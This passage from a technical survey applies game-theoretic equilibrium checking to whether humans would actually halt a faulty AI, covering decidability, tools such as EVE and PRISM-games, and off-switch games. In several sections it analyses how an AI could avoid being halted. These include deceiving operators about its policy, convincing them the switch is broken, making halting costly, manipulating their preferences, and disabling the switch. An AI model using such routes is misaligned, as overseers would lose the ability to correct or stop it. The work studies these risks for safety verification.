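At q = 0.4 this falls below 1/3 once h is above 0.25, so a human who gives the AI more than a one in four chance of being honest will let every faulty system run.

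A modeller can cover this case by separating the policy that the human expects from the one that the AI follows:

1. Write down the policy that the human believes the AI follows.
2. Work out the human's best responses to that policy.
3. Pair each of those responses with the AI's actual policy and test the halting requirement on the resulting runs.

This is a fixed-policy check in which the human is mistaken. The modeller needs evidence about what people believe, but can also try a range of values. If a fraction t of operators trust the AI completely and the rest always halt it, the chance of an unhalted fault at q = 0.4 is 0.4t. To keep that chance below 1%, fewer than one operator in forty can trust the AI completely.

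A model can also miss deception because its states record only physical facts. Kato (2026), in *Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, finds this problem in a method for analysing disputes. An announcement or a leak leaves the physical state unchanged, so the standard method treats it as having no effect. Kato adds the parties' beliefs, κ, to the physical state, s. A physical move then takes (s, κ) to (t, κ), while an announcement takes (s, κ) to (s, κ′). An older approach, the hypergame, gives each player their own version of the game, but usually takes misperceptions as given rather than including actions that create them.

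In Kato's model, beliefs include what each party thinks it can do. One of the theorems implies that evidence against a person's own moves can only add to the situations in which that person sees no reason to act. An AI might therefore avoid being halted by convincing the operator that the switch is broken, without disconnecting it. The ability formula would still be true, because the switch works, but the operator might never try it. One limit of the model is that evidence only accumulates. A successful test would add evidence that the switch works without erasing the evidence that it is broken, whereas a real operator might stop worrying after the test.

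Kato also applies the method to the 1995 negotiations over a single DVD format, in which a group of computer companies could always retaliate against the two rival camps. A stability test based on whether the group could retaliate gives the same result in every phase of the talks, while one based on whether it would retaliate distinguishes between the phases. The ability formula differs from the halting requirement in much the same way, because it checks only whether people could halt the system, not whether they would.

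People may also notice a deception that they can't explain. Alon and colleagues study agents that reason about each other to different depths. A shallow reasoner can't correctly model a deeper one, which leaves it open to exploitation. They have the shallow agent compare what it sees with what it expected and, if the two don't match, switch to a defensive policy, such as leaving the game even at a loss to itself. In two simulated games, this reduced exploitation and made outcomes more equal.

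In a repeated reporting game with q = 0.4, an honest AI would report "sound" ten times in a row with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A trusting human who keeps count would therefore have good reason to become suspicious after ten such reports. The AI could prevent this by reporting "faulty" 40% of the time, but the system would then run only 60% of the time, as it would under honest reporting. An AI whose only goal is for the system to run would gain nothing by lying about which cases were faulty, though it would have no reason to be honest either. Keeping count works as a defence only if the human knows roughly how common faults are.

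### What algorithms can decide when information is hidden

The reporting game is small enough to solve by hand, but a general check needs an algorithm for games with imperfect information, in which players see only part of the state. A strategy in such a game must choose the same action in any two situations the player cannot tell apart.

Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge prove in *Imperfect Information in Reactive Modules Games* that when these games have three or more players and LTL goals, the existence of a Nash equilibrium is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every game. E-Nash and A-Nash are therefore undecidable too. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* notes that the difficulty remains whether the modeller lists every state or describes the game more compactly.

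In *Verification of Broadcasting Multi-Agent Systems against an Epistemic Strategy Logic*, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues trace the undecidability to two features in combination: two players each see something that the other doesn't, and a third can communicate privately with both. Two operators at different sites who get their information from the same AI fit this description. Equilibrium isn't the source of the problem, since even the operators' joint ability formula, ⟨⟨{1, 2}⟩⟩F halted, has a form that *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* lists as undecidable when players remember everything they have seen.

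Several restrictions make such problems decidable again:

- Two players. Gutierrez and colleagues give an algorithm that determines whether a Nash equilibrium exists, so a game between one human and one AI is within reach.
- Ordered information. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* shows that the existence of a Nash equilibrium in deterministic strategies is decidable if the players can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. An AI that sees everything, a supervisor who sees part of it and an operator who sees part of what the supervisor sees would qualify.
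- Public actions. If everyone sees every action, E-Nash and A-Nash are decidable even when some initial facts stay hidden. Belardinelli and colleagues prove this for goals that can mention knowledge, such as "the operator knows whether there is a fault". In practice the AI could have no private channel to any one operator.
- Limited memory. With memoryless strategies, a finite game has only finitely many strategies to try. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) makes this restriction in a logic that combines strategies with knowledge.

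Under the last restriction, the operator has no memory and can't count reports, so the model can't represent someone who becomes suspicious after ten "sound" reports in a row. Gutierrez and colleagues also show that limiting strategies can create new equilibria, because a player who can't keep track of time may be unable to make a change of strategy that would benefit them.

The most surprising result is that letting players see more can add Nash equilibria but never removes any. A player considering a change of strategy can plan the whole sequence of actions in advance without observing anything, because everyone else's strategies are fixed and deterministic. Seeing more only helps the other players respond to such a change. In these models, if a system fails A-Nash, giving the operators a better view of it can't make it pass.

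That would be bad advice in the reporting game, where an operator who could see the faults would halt the faulty systems. The theorem doesn't apply there because the fault is random. Leaving out the randomness could give a badly misleading result. Suppose a modeller instead lets a third player, Nature, decide whether there is a fault, and Nature doesn't care what happens next. If Nature chooses a fault and the human continues, the human would gain by halting, so the profile isn't an equilibrium. The halting requirement then holds in every equilibrium and the system passes A-Nash, although at q = 0.2 a real human would halt nothing. The check assumes that the human knows Nature's strategy, and therefore knows about the fault.

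The model therefore needs explicit probabilities for hidden faults, which can make it harder to check. Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues studied games with chance in which each player tries to maximise the probability of achieving an LTL goal. They proved that it is undecidable in general whether a formula holds with probability one in some deterministic equilibrium. This rules out a method that works for every game, but a particular small game may still be solvable.

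### When the AI changes what people want

Suppose the AI in the fault game has the move c in place of m. Playing c leaves the human's situation exactly as it would be after p but changes what the human cares about. By the human's original preferences, halting is worth 0 and continuing is worth −10. By the preferences the human has after c, halting is still worth 0 but continuing is worth 2, perhaps because the human has come to enjoy the AI's company and no longer minds the harm.

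The modeller needs preferences to predict what the human will do, and may also use preferences to decide what counts as a fault. The verdict depends on which preferences the modeller uses for each purpose.

| Preferences that predict the choice after c | Preferences that define a fault after c | Predicted choice after c | A-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Halt | Passes |
| Altered | Original | Continue | Fails |
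| Altered | Altered | Continue | Passes, because nothing counts as a fault |

The first check passes a system whose users no longer hold the preferences in the model, so the real human lets the system continue and the fault remains. The third predicts behaviour correctly, but it counts a fault as removed if the AI changes the human's opinion of it, so an AI can pass by manipulating the human. Only the second check is useful, because it predicts the choice from the preferences the human will have when making it and judges the result by a standard the AI can't alter.

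Payoffs that depend on whether the AI played c are enough to represent this, but they can mislead if the human also acts earlier. Suppose the human first decides whether to give the AI access to users, and refusing is worth 0. If the human grants access, the AI plays c and a faulty system keeps running. The human's original preferences value that outcome at −10, so the human refuses. But if the model has a single human player whose payoff for that outcome is 2, it predicts that the human will grant access. The modeller can avoid this by treating the human before c and the human after c as two players with different payoffs.

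*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a general framework for such problems. At each step, the model includes the state of the world, s, and the human's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how the human evaluates events. The AI's actions can change both, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob originally wants the AI never to do this, but once converted he wants it to always do so, so no policy is best under both reward functions.

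Adding θ to the state of the model lets the modeller record how Bob changes, but somebody still has to decide which Bob's opinion counts. Carroll and colleagues also show that this decision can't be derived from the mathematics, because the influence can seem desirable when a different story is attached to the same numbers.

### Whose preferences should define a fault

The simplest standard is the person's prior preferences, which the AI can't change after the modeller has recorded them. It is also the one that gave the right answer after c. But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, at first approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. If Charlie's initial views defined a fault, then under the halting requirement someone might have to stop a chatbot for helping him change those patterns. The date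 of the record also matters. If Bob has already become a conspiracy theorist by then, the standard would be based on the views of a conspiracy theorist.

Prior preferences can also be a poor guide for training the AI. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial preferences pushes him into that life and keeps him there. One variation is to judge the AI by the preferences the person would have developed without it. This allows for ordinary changes of mind, but it gives the AI no credit for helping someone change for the better, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI.

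Maximising the person's current preferences instead would respect what they want now, but it would also give the AI a reason to change those preferences. The original Bob values the first dose of conspiracy theories at −100, and the converted Bob values each later one at +100, so converting him is worthwhile for the AI by the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for models with a single, irreversible change of preferences. Influence becomes optimal over a long enough period if the AI can satisfy the altered human better on average than it could ever satisfy the original one.

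Judging everything by the person's final preferences is worse still, because the AI then benefits from converting Bob in a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare this standard to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people rate answers after reading them. They compare the current-preference standard to recommender systems that maximise engagement. An AI might therefore learn a move like c without anybody intending it. Making the AI consider only the immediate future doesn't reliably help, since clickbait pleases people at once and they lose trust only later.

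A separate ban on influence avoids choosing between the original and altered preferences. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an inactive AI. A policy influences the human if it changes the probabilities of the different sequences of cognitive states that the human could go through:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_inactive).

In a deterministic model, a checker can run the system alongside a copy in which the AI is inactive, and label a state "influenced" whenever the human's preferences differ between the two. The ban is then the formula G ¬influenced. An ordinary model checker can test this formula on every run without predicting what anyone will choose. The formula fails if the AI can play c.

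The ban has to cover only preferences. In Carroll and colleagues' definition, θ also includes beliefs, so an AI that honestly reported a fault would count as influencing the human. Even a ban limited to preferences would rule out much teaching and therapy. When Carroll and colleagues required the AI to leave the human's development unchanged, doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of their examples. What counts as doing nothing may also be unclear, especially once people rely on the system.

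The ban also ignores the AI's intentions, because the effect is what matters for a halting check. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, count only deliberate steering as influence. Carey and Everitt also define their conditions by behaviour, so that a tester can work without access to the AI's internals.

Carroll and colleagues propose a compromise that allows influence only if the policy is "unambiguously desirable", meaning that it scores at least as well as an inactive AI under every reward function the human might come to have. Suppose an inactive AI is worth 0 under both sets of preferences in our example. Playing c and continuing is worth 2 to the altered human but −10 to the original one, so this policy fails the test. The test has the same weakness as a ban, because Bob's two selves disagree so completely that only inaction passes.

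We could also ask people which changes in themselves they would welcome. Someone might be glad to learn to like exercise but not a faulty AI system. Carroll and colleagues' framework can express such wishes only indirectly. Rational verification can express them more directly, because its players have preferences over whole runs. If the states record what the human wants at each step, the original human can rank runs that contain c below runs that don't.

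Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and conclude that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They want a standard that an AI could safely maximise, which is a harder problem than deciding when people should halt it. A halting check needs only a list of faults, many of which, such as acting outside the system's permissions, don't depend on how the user feels about them. Somebody still has to choose the list and revise it as values change. The AI should have no part in either, because it could then influence the standard instead of influencing the user.

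The table shows what the equilibrium check detects and what the model has to include. The ability formula is true in every row.

| What the AI does | Does the equilibrium check detect it? | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Makes halting costly for the human | Yes | Payoffs that include the human's dependence |
| Withholds information about a fault | Yes | Faults that occur with a stated probability, and a human who sees only the report |
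| Deceives the human about its own policy | No | A human who responds to the policy they expect, paired with the AI's real policy |
| Convinces the human that the switch is broken | Not in a model with only physical states | Beliefs as part of the state, and actions that change them |
| Changes preferences so that the human accepts a fault | Only with the right preferences in each role | Altered preferences for prediction, and a fixed standard for faults |
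| Changes preferences when there is no fault | No | A separate ban, such as G ¬influenced |

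## Running the check: algorithms, cost and tools

The fault game has only eight strategy profiles, so we could test each one by hand. Most games have infinitely many, because a strategy can depend on everything that has happened so far. A program therefore has to find the equilibria without listing every profile. For players with LTL goals, *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* describes a method and implements it in EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment.

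### Searching for an equilibrium

With dichotomous goals, only players whose goals fail (the losers) can gain by changing strategy. A run can therefore come from a Nash equilibrium if, whenever a loser departs from it, the other players can still stop that loser from succeeding. EVE looks for such runs in five steps:

1. Turn every goal into a parity condition. EVE translates each LTL goal into an automaton that reads the run and assigns a number, called a priority, to each state. The goal holds exactly when the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. EVE then combines the automata with the game, so that each position also records what the automata remember.
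2. Guess which players achieve their goals. EVE tries every possible set of winners if it has to.
3. For each loser, compute the punishment region, meaning the positions from which the other players together can keep that player losing. This is a two-player game in which the others commit to their moves first and the loser replies.
4. Delete every position outside the punishment region of any loser. Then delete every combination of moves that would let a loser escape from the region by changing only their own move.
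5. Search what remains for a run on which all the winners achieve their goals and the property φ holds.

If step 5 finds a run for some set of winners, the answer to E-Nash is yes. The run also provides the strategies. Everyone follows it, and if a loser departs from it, the others switch to punishing that player.

EVE answers A-Nash by running the same search with ¬φ in place of φ. If it finds an equilibrium, the answer is no, and the equilibrium is a counterexample that an engineer can study. If it finds none, the answer is yes, and a Non-Emptiness test then shows whether the system passed only because it has no equilibria at all.

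### The fault game, step by step

To run this method on the fault game, we need dichotomous goals that lead to the same choices as the original payoffs. Let "harmed" be true in the final state after p and continue, and let "stranded" be true in the final state after m and halt, where the human has lost a service they depend on. The human's goal is G ¬(harmed ∨ stranded), so they still want to halt after p and continue after m. The AI's goal is G ¬halted.

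The final state of a run determines whether each goal is met, so we can assign priorities directly to the game's states. The two halted states have priority 1 for the AI, and the harmed and stranded states have priority 1 for the human. All other priorities are 0.

The AI's punishment region contains the start, both decision states and both halted states, because in each of them the human either can still halt the system or has already halted it. The human's punishment region contains only the harmed and stranded states, because from every other state the human can still reach their goal whatever the AI does.

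| Guessed winners | What remains after step 4 | Run found | Halting requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | The whole game | m, then continue | Fails |
| Human only | The AI's punishment region | p, then halt | Holds |
| AI only | Nothing reachable, since the start is deleted | None | |
| Neither | Nothing reachable, since the start is deleted | None | |

The answer is yes for E-Nash and no for A-Nash, as with the original payoffs. If the AI also had the move b, which disconnects the switch, the start would no longer be in the AI's punishment region. The second row would then have no run, and the answer for E-Nash would also be no.

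The safe run in the second row depends on the human's threat to halt after m, even though halting then would defeat the human's own goal. Step 3 allows this because it assumes that the other players will do anything to keep the loser from achieving its goal. The method therefore finds Nash equilibria that depend on empty threats along with the others.

Subgame-perfect equilibria need a different method. Brice uses a "negotiation function", which labels each position with the payoff that the player moving there can insist on. Suppose a player gets 1 for achieving their goal and 0 otherwise. If the human might do anything, the AI can insist only on 0 at the start. But the human can get 1 after m by continuing and won't accept 0. Updating the labels to reflect this lets the AI insist on 1, which rules out the run in which it plays p and the human halts. The labels stop changing after two rounds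 here. In mean-payoff games, repeating this update may never reach the final labels, so Brice computes them another way.

### How the cost grows

Step 1 takes the most computation. The automaton for an LTL goal of length n can need around 2^(2ⁿ) states, which is about 65,000 when n is 4 and more than four billion when n is 5. E-Nash with LTL goals is 2EXPTIME-complete, meaning that some algorithm solves it in doubly exponential time and that every other problem solvable in such time can be efficiently translated into it. Therefore, no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential growth in the worst case.

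The double exponent applies to the length of the goals. If the goals stay the same, EVE's running time is polynomial in the number of states and exponential in the number of players. But engineers usually describe a system by its variables, and each true-or-false variable can double the number of states, so 20 such variables can produce more than a million states. The worst case for goals is rarer than one might expect from the formula. For example, the automaton for G ¬halted needs only two states.

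*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* shows that simpler goals make the problem much easier. One option is GR(1), short for "general reactivity of rank 1", a class of LTL formulas of the form

(GF ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF ψₘ) → (GF φ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF φₙ),

where each ψ and φ describes a single state. In words, if the first list of conditions keeps recurring, so does the second.

The halting requirement doesn't have this form, but we can rewrite it by adding one bit of memory to the model. Let "unresolved" become true when a fault occurs and false when the system halts. Then G(fault → F halted) is equivalent to GF ¬unresolved, a GR(1) formula with no assumptions. In the fault game, we can rewrite both players' goals too, because the final states are permanent. For example, G ¬halted is equivalent to GF ¬halted.

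The table below compares these cases with ability formulas and with the fixed-policy check, in which the AI's policy is given. The ATL result comes from Alur and colleagues' 2002 paper, and the fixed-policy results come from *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games*. In an NP problem, every yes answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly, and in a coNP problem every no answer does. A PSPACE problem needs only a polynomial amount of memory, and all three classes lie far below 2EXPTIME.

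| Problem | Complexity | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ability formula in plain ATL | Polynomial time | The checker works backwards from the target, adding states from which the group can force the next step |
| E-Nash, LTL goals and LTL property | 2EXPTIME-complete | The goals can need automata of doubly exponential size |
| E-Nash, GR(1) goals and LTL property | PSPACE-complete | The goals are now cheap, and the LTL property costs as much as in ordinary model checking |
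| E-Nash, GR(1) goals and GR(1) property | Polynomial time for a fixed number of players | No large automata are needed, but the number of sets of winners grows with the number of players |
| E-Nash, mean-payoff goals and LTL property | PSPACE-complete | The LTL property is again the expensive part |
| E-Nash, mean-payoff goals and GR(1) property | NP-complete | A suitable equilibrium has a short proof |
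| Fixed policy, parity goals, Nash or subgame-perfect | coNP-complete | A bad equilibrium has a short proof |
| Fixed policy, mean-payoff goals, Nash or subgame-perfect | coNP-complete | A bad equilibrium has a short proof |
| Fixed policy, energy goals, Nash or subgame-perfect | Undecidable | Stored energy can act as an unlimited counter, so a game can imitate any computer program |

The coNP result for parity goals assumes that the goals have already been translated into parity conditions, and that translation is the step that makes E-Nash so hard to compute. The result therefore doesn't mean that fixing the AI's policy removes the double exponential.

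Under plain subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy can pass the check simply because no equilibrium exists. Brice's repaired version prevents this but makes the mean-payoff check somewhat harder. The problem becomes complete for Pᴺᴾ, the class of problems a program could solve in polynomial time if it got instant answers to NP questions.

An energy goal requires a player to keep a running total, such as fuel or money, from falling below zero. It would be a natural way to model an overseer whose attention runs down and recovers. For energy goals under Nash equilibrium, a known search will eventually find a bad equilibrium if there is one, but may run forever if the policy is safe. If the human's payoffs instead shrink with delay at a general discount rate, the known search finishes if the policy passes but may never finish if it fails. It is an open question whether any algorithm always finishes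 in this case.

A modeller can instead represent a human who cares about delay by giving them a payoff of 1/(1 + n) for reaching a target after n steps. The fixed-policy check is then coNP-complete for Nash equilibrium and PSPACE-complete for subgame-perfect equilibrium.

### A stronger ability formula

Checking ATL\* formulas, which combine ability with full LTL, doesn't require predicting what players will do, but it is also 2EXPTIME-complete, as Najib (2026) notes in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*. Najib adds payoffs to the logic, so that a formula can require one strategy to secure both a temporal property and a minimum average payoff. This extension doesn't raise the complexity class when there is a single payoff to guarantee, and the version based on plain ATL has lower complexity.

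For the fault game, we could use this logic to write

AG(fault → ⟨⟨human⟩⟩_{payoff ≥ 0} F halted),

meaning that after any fault the human can halt the system without ending up below 0. With the original payoffs this fails, because halting after m gives the human −4. The formula therefore detects the AI's attempt to make itself indispensable, without anyone computing an equilibrium.

This formula can't replace an equilibrium check, because it doesn't compare halting with continuing. If halting after m were worth −1, the human would halt and the system would pass A-Nash, but the formula would still fail. Lowering the threshold to −1 would let that system pass, but it would also pass a system whose human could get 0 by halting and 1 by continuing, and who would therefore let it run.

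### EVE and its rivals

The EVE researchers compared their tool with PRALINE and MCMAS. PRALINE computes Nash equilibria for a simpler class of goals. MCMAS is a model checker for multi-agent systems that can express, in a logic of strategies, that an equilibrium exists. One test was a gossip protocol, in which servers alternate between answering clients and exchanging updates. Each server's goal was to exchange updates infinitely often. The A-Nash question was whether, in every equilibrium, at least one server answers clients infinitely often, and the answer was yes.

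The table gives times in seconds for this question on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory. The researchers stopped any run that had not finished after two hours.

| Players | States | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.26 | 27.85 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.41 | 548.82 | 3,272.57 |
| 5 | 32 | 25.77 | Over 7,200 | Over 7,200 |
| 6 | 64 | 336.42 | Over 7,200 | Over 7,200 |
| 7 | 128 | Over 7,200 | Over 7,200 | Over 7,200 |

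EVE's lead comes partly from how the researchers encoded the problem for the other tools, which can't solve A-Nash directly. They added two players who both achieve their goals if the property being searched for holds, and who otherwise play the coin-matching game, which has no equilibrium. This removes every equilibrium without the property but makes the game larger. The gap was smaller when the tools only had to check whether an equilibrium exists, which needs no extra players. With five servers, EVE took 2.3 seconds and PRALINE took 10, while MCMAS still ran out of time.

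In a second test, players voted on who could read or write a shared file. The game with eight players had only nine states, but EVE took 747 seconds to answer A-Nash because of the number of players and their 1,280 transitions. In a third test, two robots had to cross a grid with obstacles, and EVE looked for an equilibrium in which they never collide. A seven-by-seven grid had 228 states on average and took 49 seconds. EVE spent most of the time in these tests translating the goals and the system into a parity game, as the theory predicts.

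A tool like EVE can handle the three players in a model of one AI system, an operator and a supervisor, if the rest of the model fits into perhaps a few hundred states. Nobody can list the states of a large language model, so the modeller has to reduce its behaviour to a few moves, such as p and m. The accuracy of the result depends on how well those moves represent the system's behaviour.

Other tools have narrower uses. EAGLE checks whether a given complete strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium for players whose goals are CTL formulas. It could test a predicted pattern of behaviour, but it doesn't search for others. UPPAAL uses repeated simulation to find approximate equilibria.

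### When two equivalent models give different answers

Two models are bisimilar if each can match the other step by step, with the same actions available and the same labels true. Bisimilar models satisfy the same temporal formulas, so engineers routinely replace a large model with a smaller bisimilar one before checking it. When the check involves equilibria, this replacement can change the answer, depending on what information the players' strategies can use.

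In PRALINE and MCMAS, a strategy depends on the states that the game has visited, while in EVE it can also depend on the actions that led there. The difference matters when either of two players could depart from the plan and bring the game to the same state. Someone who sees only the state can't tell which player did so, and may not know whom to punish. In a bisimilar model with two copies of that state, one for each player's departure, they could tell from the state who was responsible.

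One test compared EVE with PRALINE and MCMAS on a pair of bisimilar three-player games. In the first game, only EVE found an equilibrium. In the second, EVE and PRALINE both found one. MCMAS also found one in the smaller versions of the second game, but missed it in a version with 12 states because its strategies have no memory.

An A-Nash property must hold in every equilibrium, so it passes by default if a tool finds none. A halting requirement could therefore pass in one tool and fail in another for the same system. The modeller should choose the kind of strategy that matches what the overseers can observe. If they have a reliable log of the AI's actions, strategies should depend on actions. If they see only the results, strategies should depend only on states, and merging states that satisfy the same temporal formulas may not be safe.

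### Games with chance

Modelling hidden faults or unreliable people requires probabilities, which make E-Nash undecidable in general. *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals* (Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) proves this for turn-based games with only three players, whereas an earlier proof needed nine.

The proof turns a simple computer with two counters into a game with three players. One player operates the machine and wants it to run forever. The other two can each leave the game at any time. Hyland and colleagues choose the probabilities so that these two have no reason to leave if and only if the first player updates the counters correctly. An equilibrium in which the first player is certain to win therefore exists only if the machine runs forever, and no algorithm can determine whether every such machine does.

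The problem becomes decidable if strategies have limited memory. It is PSPACE-complete for strategies with no memory and for strategies with at most |St|ᵏ memory states, where |St| is the number of states in the game and k is a fixed number. Preventing players from observing one another's actions does not make the problem decidable. Checking whether a given profile is an equilibrium is decidable for all the kinds of strategy in the paper, as long as the profile has a finite description.

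Limiting the players' memory can change the result of the check as well as how much computation it needs. In one of the paper's examples, the game has two equilibria when players have no memory, and the second player has no chance of success in either. Allowing a little memory adds an equilibrium in which both players succeed with probability 1/3. If the second player's goal were to keep a faulty system running, a check that assumed no memory would miss the risk of that happening.

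Games with chance are also decidable when two players have exactly opposite goals. But a human and an AI usually share some interests, so this result doesn't cover most of the games that matter here. Brice shows that games can also be decidable when players have extreme attitudes to risk. For games whose rewards come only at the end, finding an equilibrium with payoffs in a given range is undecidable if players maximise their expected payoff, but NP-complete if every player is either extremely averse to risk or extremely drawn to it.

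### Fixing the number of steps

Another way to avoid undecidability is to end the game after a set number of steps. This suits a halting requirement with a deadline. If players can randomise, it also guarantees that an equilibrium exists, because working backwards from the last step always produces one. This prevents a system from passing only because there were no equilibria to check.

Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, study how hard it is to check whether a given strategy profile is an equilibrium in such games when each player wants to reach some target. They prove that checking a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case, while checking a subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE, even though subgame-perfect equilibrium is the stricter concept.

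To check a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a program only needs to confirm, at each point separately, that no player could gain by changing a single move. A strategy profile can be a Nash equilibrium even if players would act foolishly at points the game never reaches. To check for one, the program therefore has to work out each player's best complete alternative strategy, and the steps of that calculation depend on one another. The amount of computation is exponential partly because a short number can describe a very long game, as when thirty binary digits specify a billion steps.

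### PRISM-games

The main tool for games with chance is PRISM-games, which also handles simultaneous moves and rewards. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes how it computes both Nash and correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal gives each player a suggested action, and no player gains by ignoring theirs. For a one-round game, the tool can find the best correlated equilibrium by solving a linear program with one variable for each combination of actions.

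A game can have many equilibria, so PRISM-games selects one by the user's choice of criterion, either the highest total payoff or the smallest difference between players' payoffs. In an example with three cars at a junction, the total is highest when the second car gives way, and the payoffs are 5, −5 and 5. In the fairest Nash equilibrium, the cars nearly always give way and each gets between −9 and −10. With a shared signal, the second car goes half the time and the other two go the other half, so each car gets 0 on average.

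Choosing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff can hide a bad equilibrium, as in the guilt example, and the fairness rule doesn't always reveal it. Suppose the two operators who must press their buttons together have only one round, and each gets 1 for a halt. They get the same payoff as each other whether both press or neither does, so the fairness rule can't distinguish between these two equilibria.

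Reversing the payoffs to look for the worst case doesn't work either because, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out, the equilibria of the reversed game need not be equilibria of the original. For example, one operator pressing alone is an equilibrium in the reversed version of this game, but in the original the other operator would gain by pressing too. For two players and one round, one of the methods behind the tool computes every Nash equilibrium before choosing the best, so a modified version could report the worst instead.

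Among the tools in this section, PRISM-games has the clearest record of recent development. It gained support for Nash equilibria around 2020, for correlated equilibria by 2022, and in 2024 for psychological games, whose payoffs depend on expectations. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) still treats it as the closest existing tool that works from an explicit model. EVE's code is public, but anyone planning to use it or the older tools should first check that they still run.

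### Learning an equilibrium instead of computing one

All these tools need a model that gives the probability of every transition. Adalat and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, so they need only a simulator. Each player has a temporal goal and a minimum probability of achieving it. The method has four stages:

1. Translate each goal into an automaton, and reward the player at the end of an episode if the automaton accepts it. The player's average reward is then the probability of achieving the goal.
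2. Train all the players together.
3. Hold the other players' strategies fixed and train each player further, to see whether it can do better alone. If the gains add up to more than 0.05, train the whole group once more.
4. Run the final strategies in new episodes to estimate how often each goal holds.

The researchers tried several learning algorithms on eight games, including pursuit games, a repeated stag hunt and games about shared resources. For each game, they reported the player and algorithm with the best results in an initial test. In six of the eight games, that player achieved its goal in more than 90% of new episodes.

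Stability was weakest in a harvesting game, in which players collect apples and can zap one another. The selected player succeeded 81.7% of the time, just above the 80% threshold, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 77.4% to 86.0%, so the threshold may not have been met. Training single players further produced total gains of 0.206, four times the tolerance. Only one of the algorithms has been proved to converge to an equilibrium, under certain conditions. It finished on the stag hunt but ran out of time after 96 hours on the other games.

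The confidence intervals are sound for a fixed set of strategies. With n new episodes and 95% confidence, the margin of error is √(ln(40)/(2n)), or about 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 episodes. To show using this margin that a system halts at least 99% of the time, a tester would need about 18,400 episodes with no failures.

Stability is harder to establish. Even if further training finds no way for a player to gain, a better strategy may still exist. A learned profile is therefore good evidence that an approximate equilibrium with the property exists, but not a proof.

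Training is much weaker evidence about all equilibria. Suppose that training on the fault game settled on the equilibrium in which the AI plays p and the human would halt after either move. The system would halt in every test episode, and neither player could gain if it alone trained further. But the game would still have the two equilibria in which the AI plays m and the system keeps running. Training again from different starting points might find them, but failing to find them would not show that they don't exist.

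In one of the pursuit games, a guard needed to catch an intruder with probability at least 0.3. Solving the game numerically showed that the intruder could hold the guard's chances to about 0.13. The guard's chances are therefore at most about 0.18 in any profile where no player could gain more than 0.05 by changing strategy. No amount of training could have met the threshold, but establishing this for all equilibria required analysing the game itself.

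Learning can still help with A-Nash by searching for counterexamples. A tester could reward the simulated AI for avoiding a halt, train the simulated human on the human's own payoffs, and look for a stable profile in which a fault occurs and the human doesn't halt the AI. Finding one would be strong evidence against a safety claim, even in a system too large for EVE or PRISM-games.

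## What solved off-switch games show about human and AI play

In an off-switch game, an AI decides whether to leave a human the chance to stop it. Researchers have already solved a family of these small games by hand. Each game has explicit payoffs and a prediction of how the players will behave, so we can test the halting requirement on it directly.

### The original game

The basic version comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). An AI is considering an action worth u to a human. The human knows u, while the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI moves first and has three options:

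- Act: the AI disables the switch, or bypasses the human in some other way, and takes the action. Both players get u.
- Wait: the AI proposes the action. If the human approves it, both players get u. If the human switches the AI off, both get 0.
- Switch itself off: both players get 0.

The payoffs are shared because the AI's goal is to maximise the human's utility, even though it isn't sure what that utility is.

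A rational human approves the action if u is positive and switches the AI off if u is negative, so waiting gives max(u, 0). This is never less than u and never less than 0. Taking averages over the AI's beliefs gives

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. So waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the AI thinks u could be either positive or negative.

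Suppose the AI believes the action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 8 on average, switching itself off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 9 if the human stops only the harmful action. For the halting requirement, we count a harmful proposed action as a fault. The game has four Nash equilibria in deterministic strategies. In one, the AI waits and the human stops only the harmful action, so the requirement holds. In the other three, the AI acts without asking, while the human plans to approve everything, to reject everything, or to get every decision wrong. The AI never consults the human, so the human gains nothing by changing plans.

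The answer is therefore yes for E-Nash and no for A-Nash, as in the fault game. But the only subgame-perfect equilibrium here is safe, because a human who was consulted would choose the better option, whereas the only one in the fault game was unsafe. The difference comes from the shared payoff. If the AI in the fault game had the human's payoffs, it would get 0 from p and −2 from m, so it would play p.

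### How human error reverses the result

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, then with the same numbers, waiting is worth 9(1 − ε) − ε = 9 − 10ε, while acting is still worth 8. The AI prefers to act when ε is above 10%.

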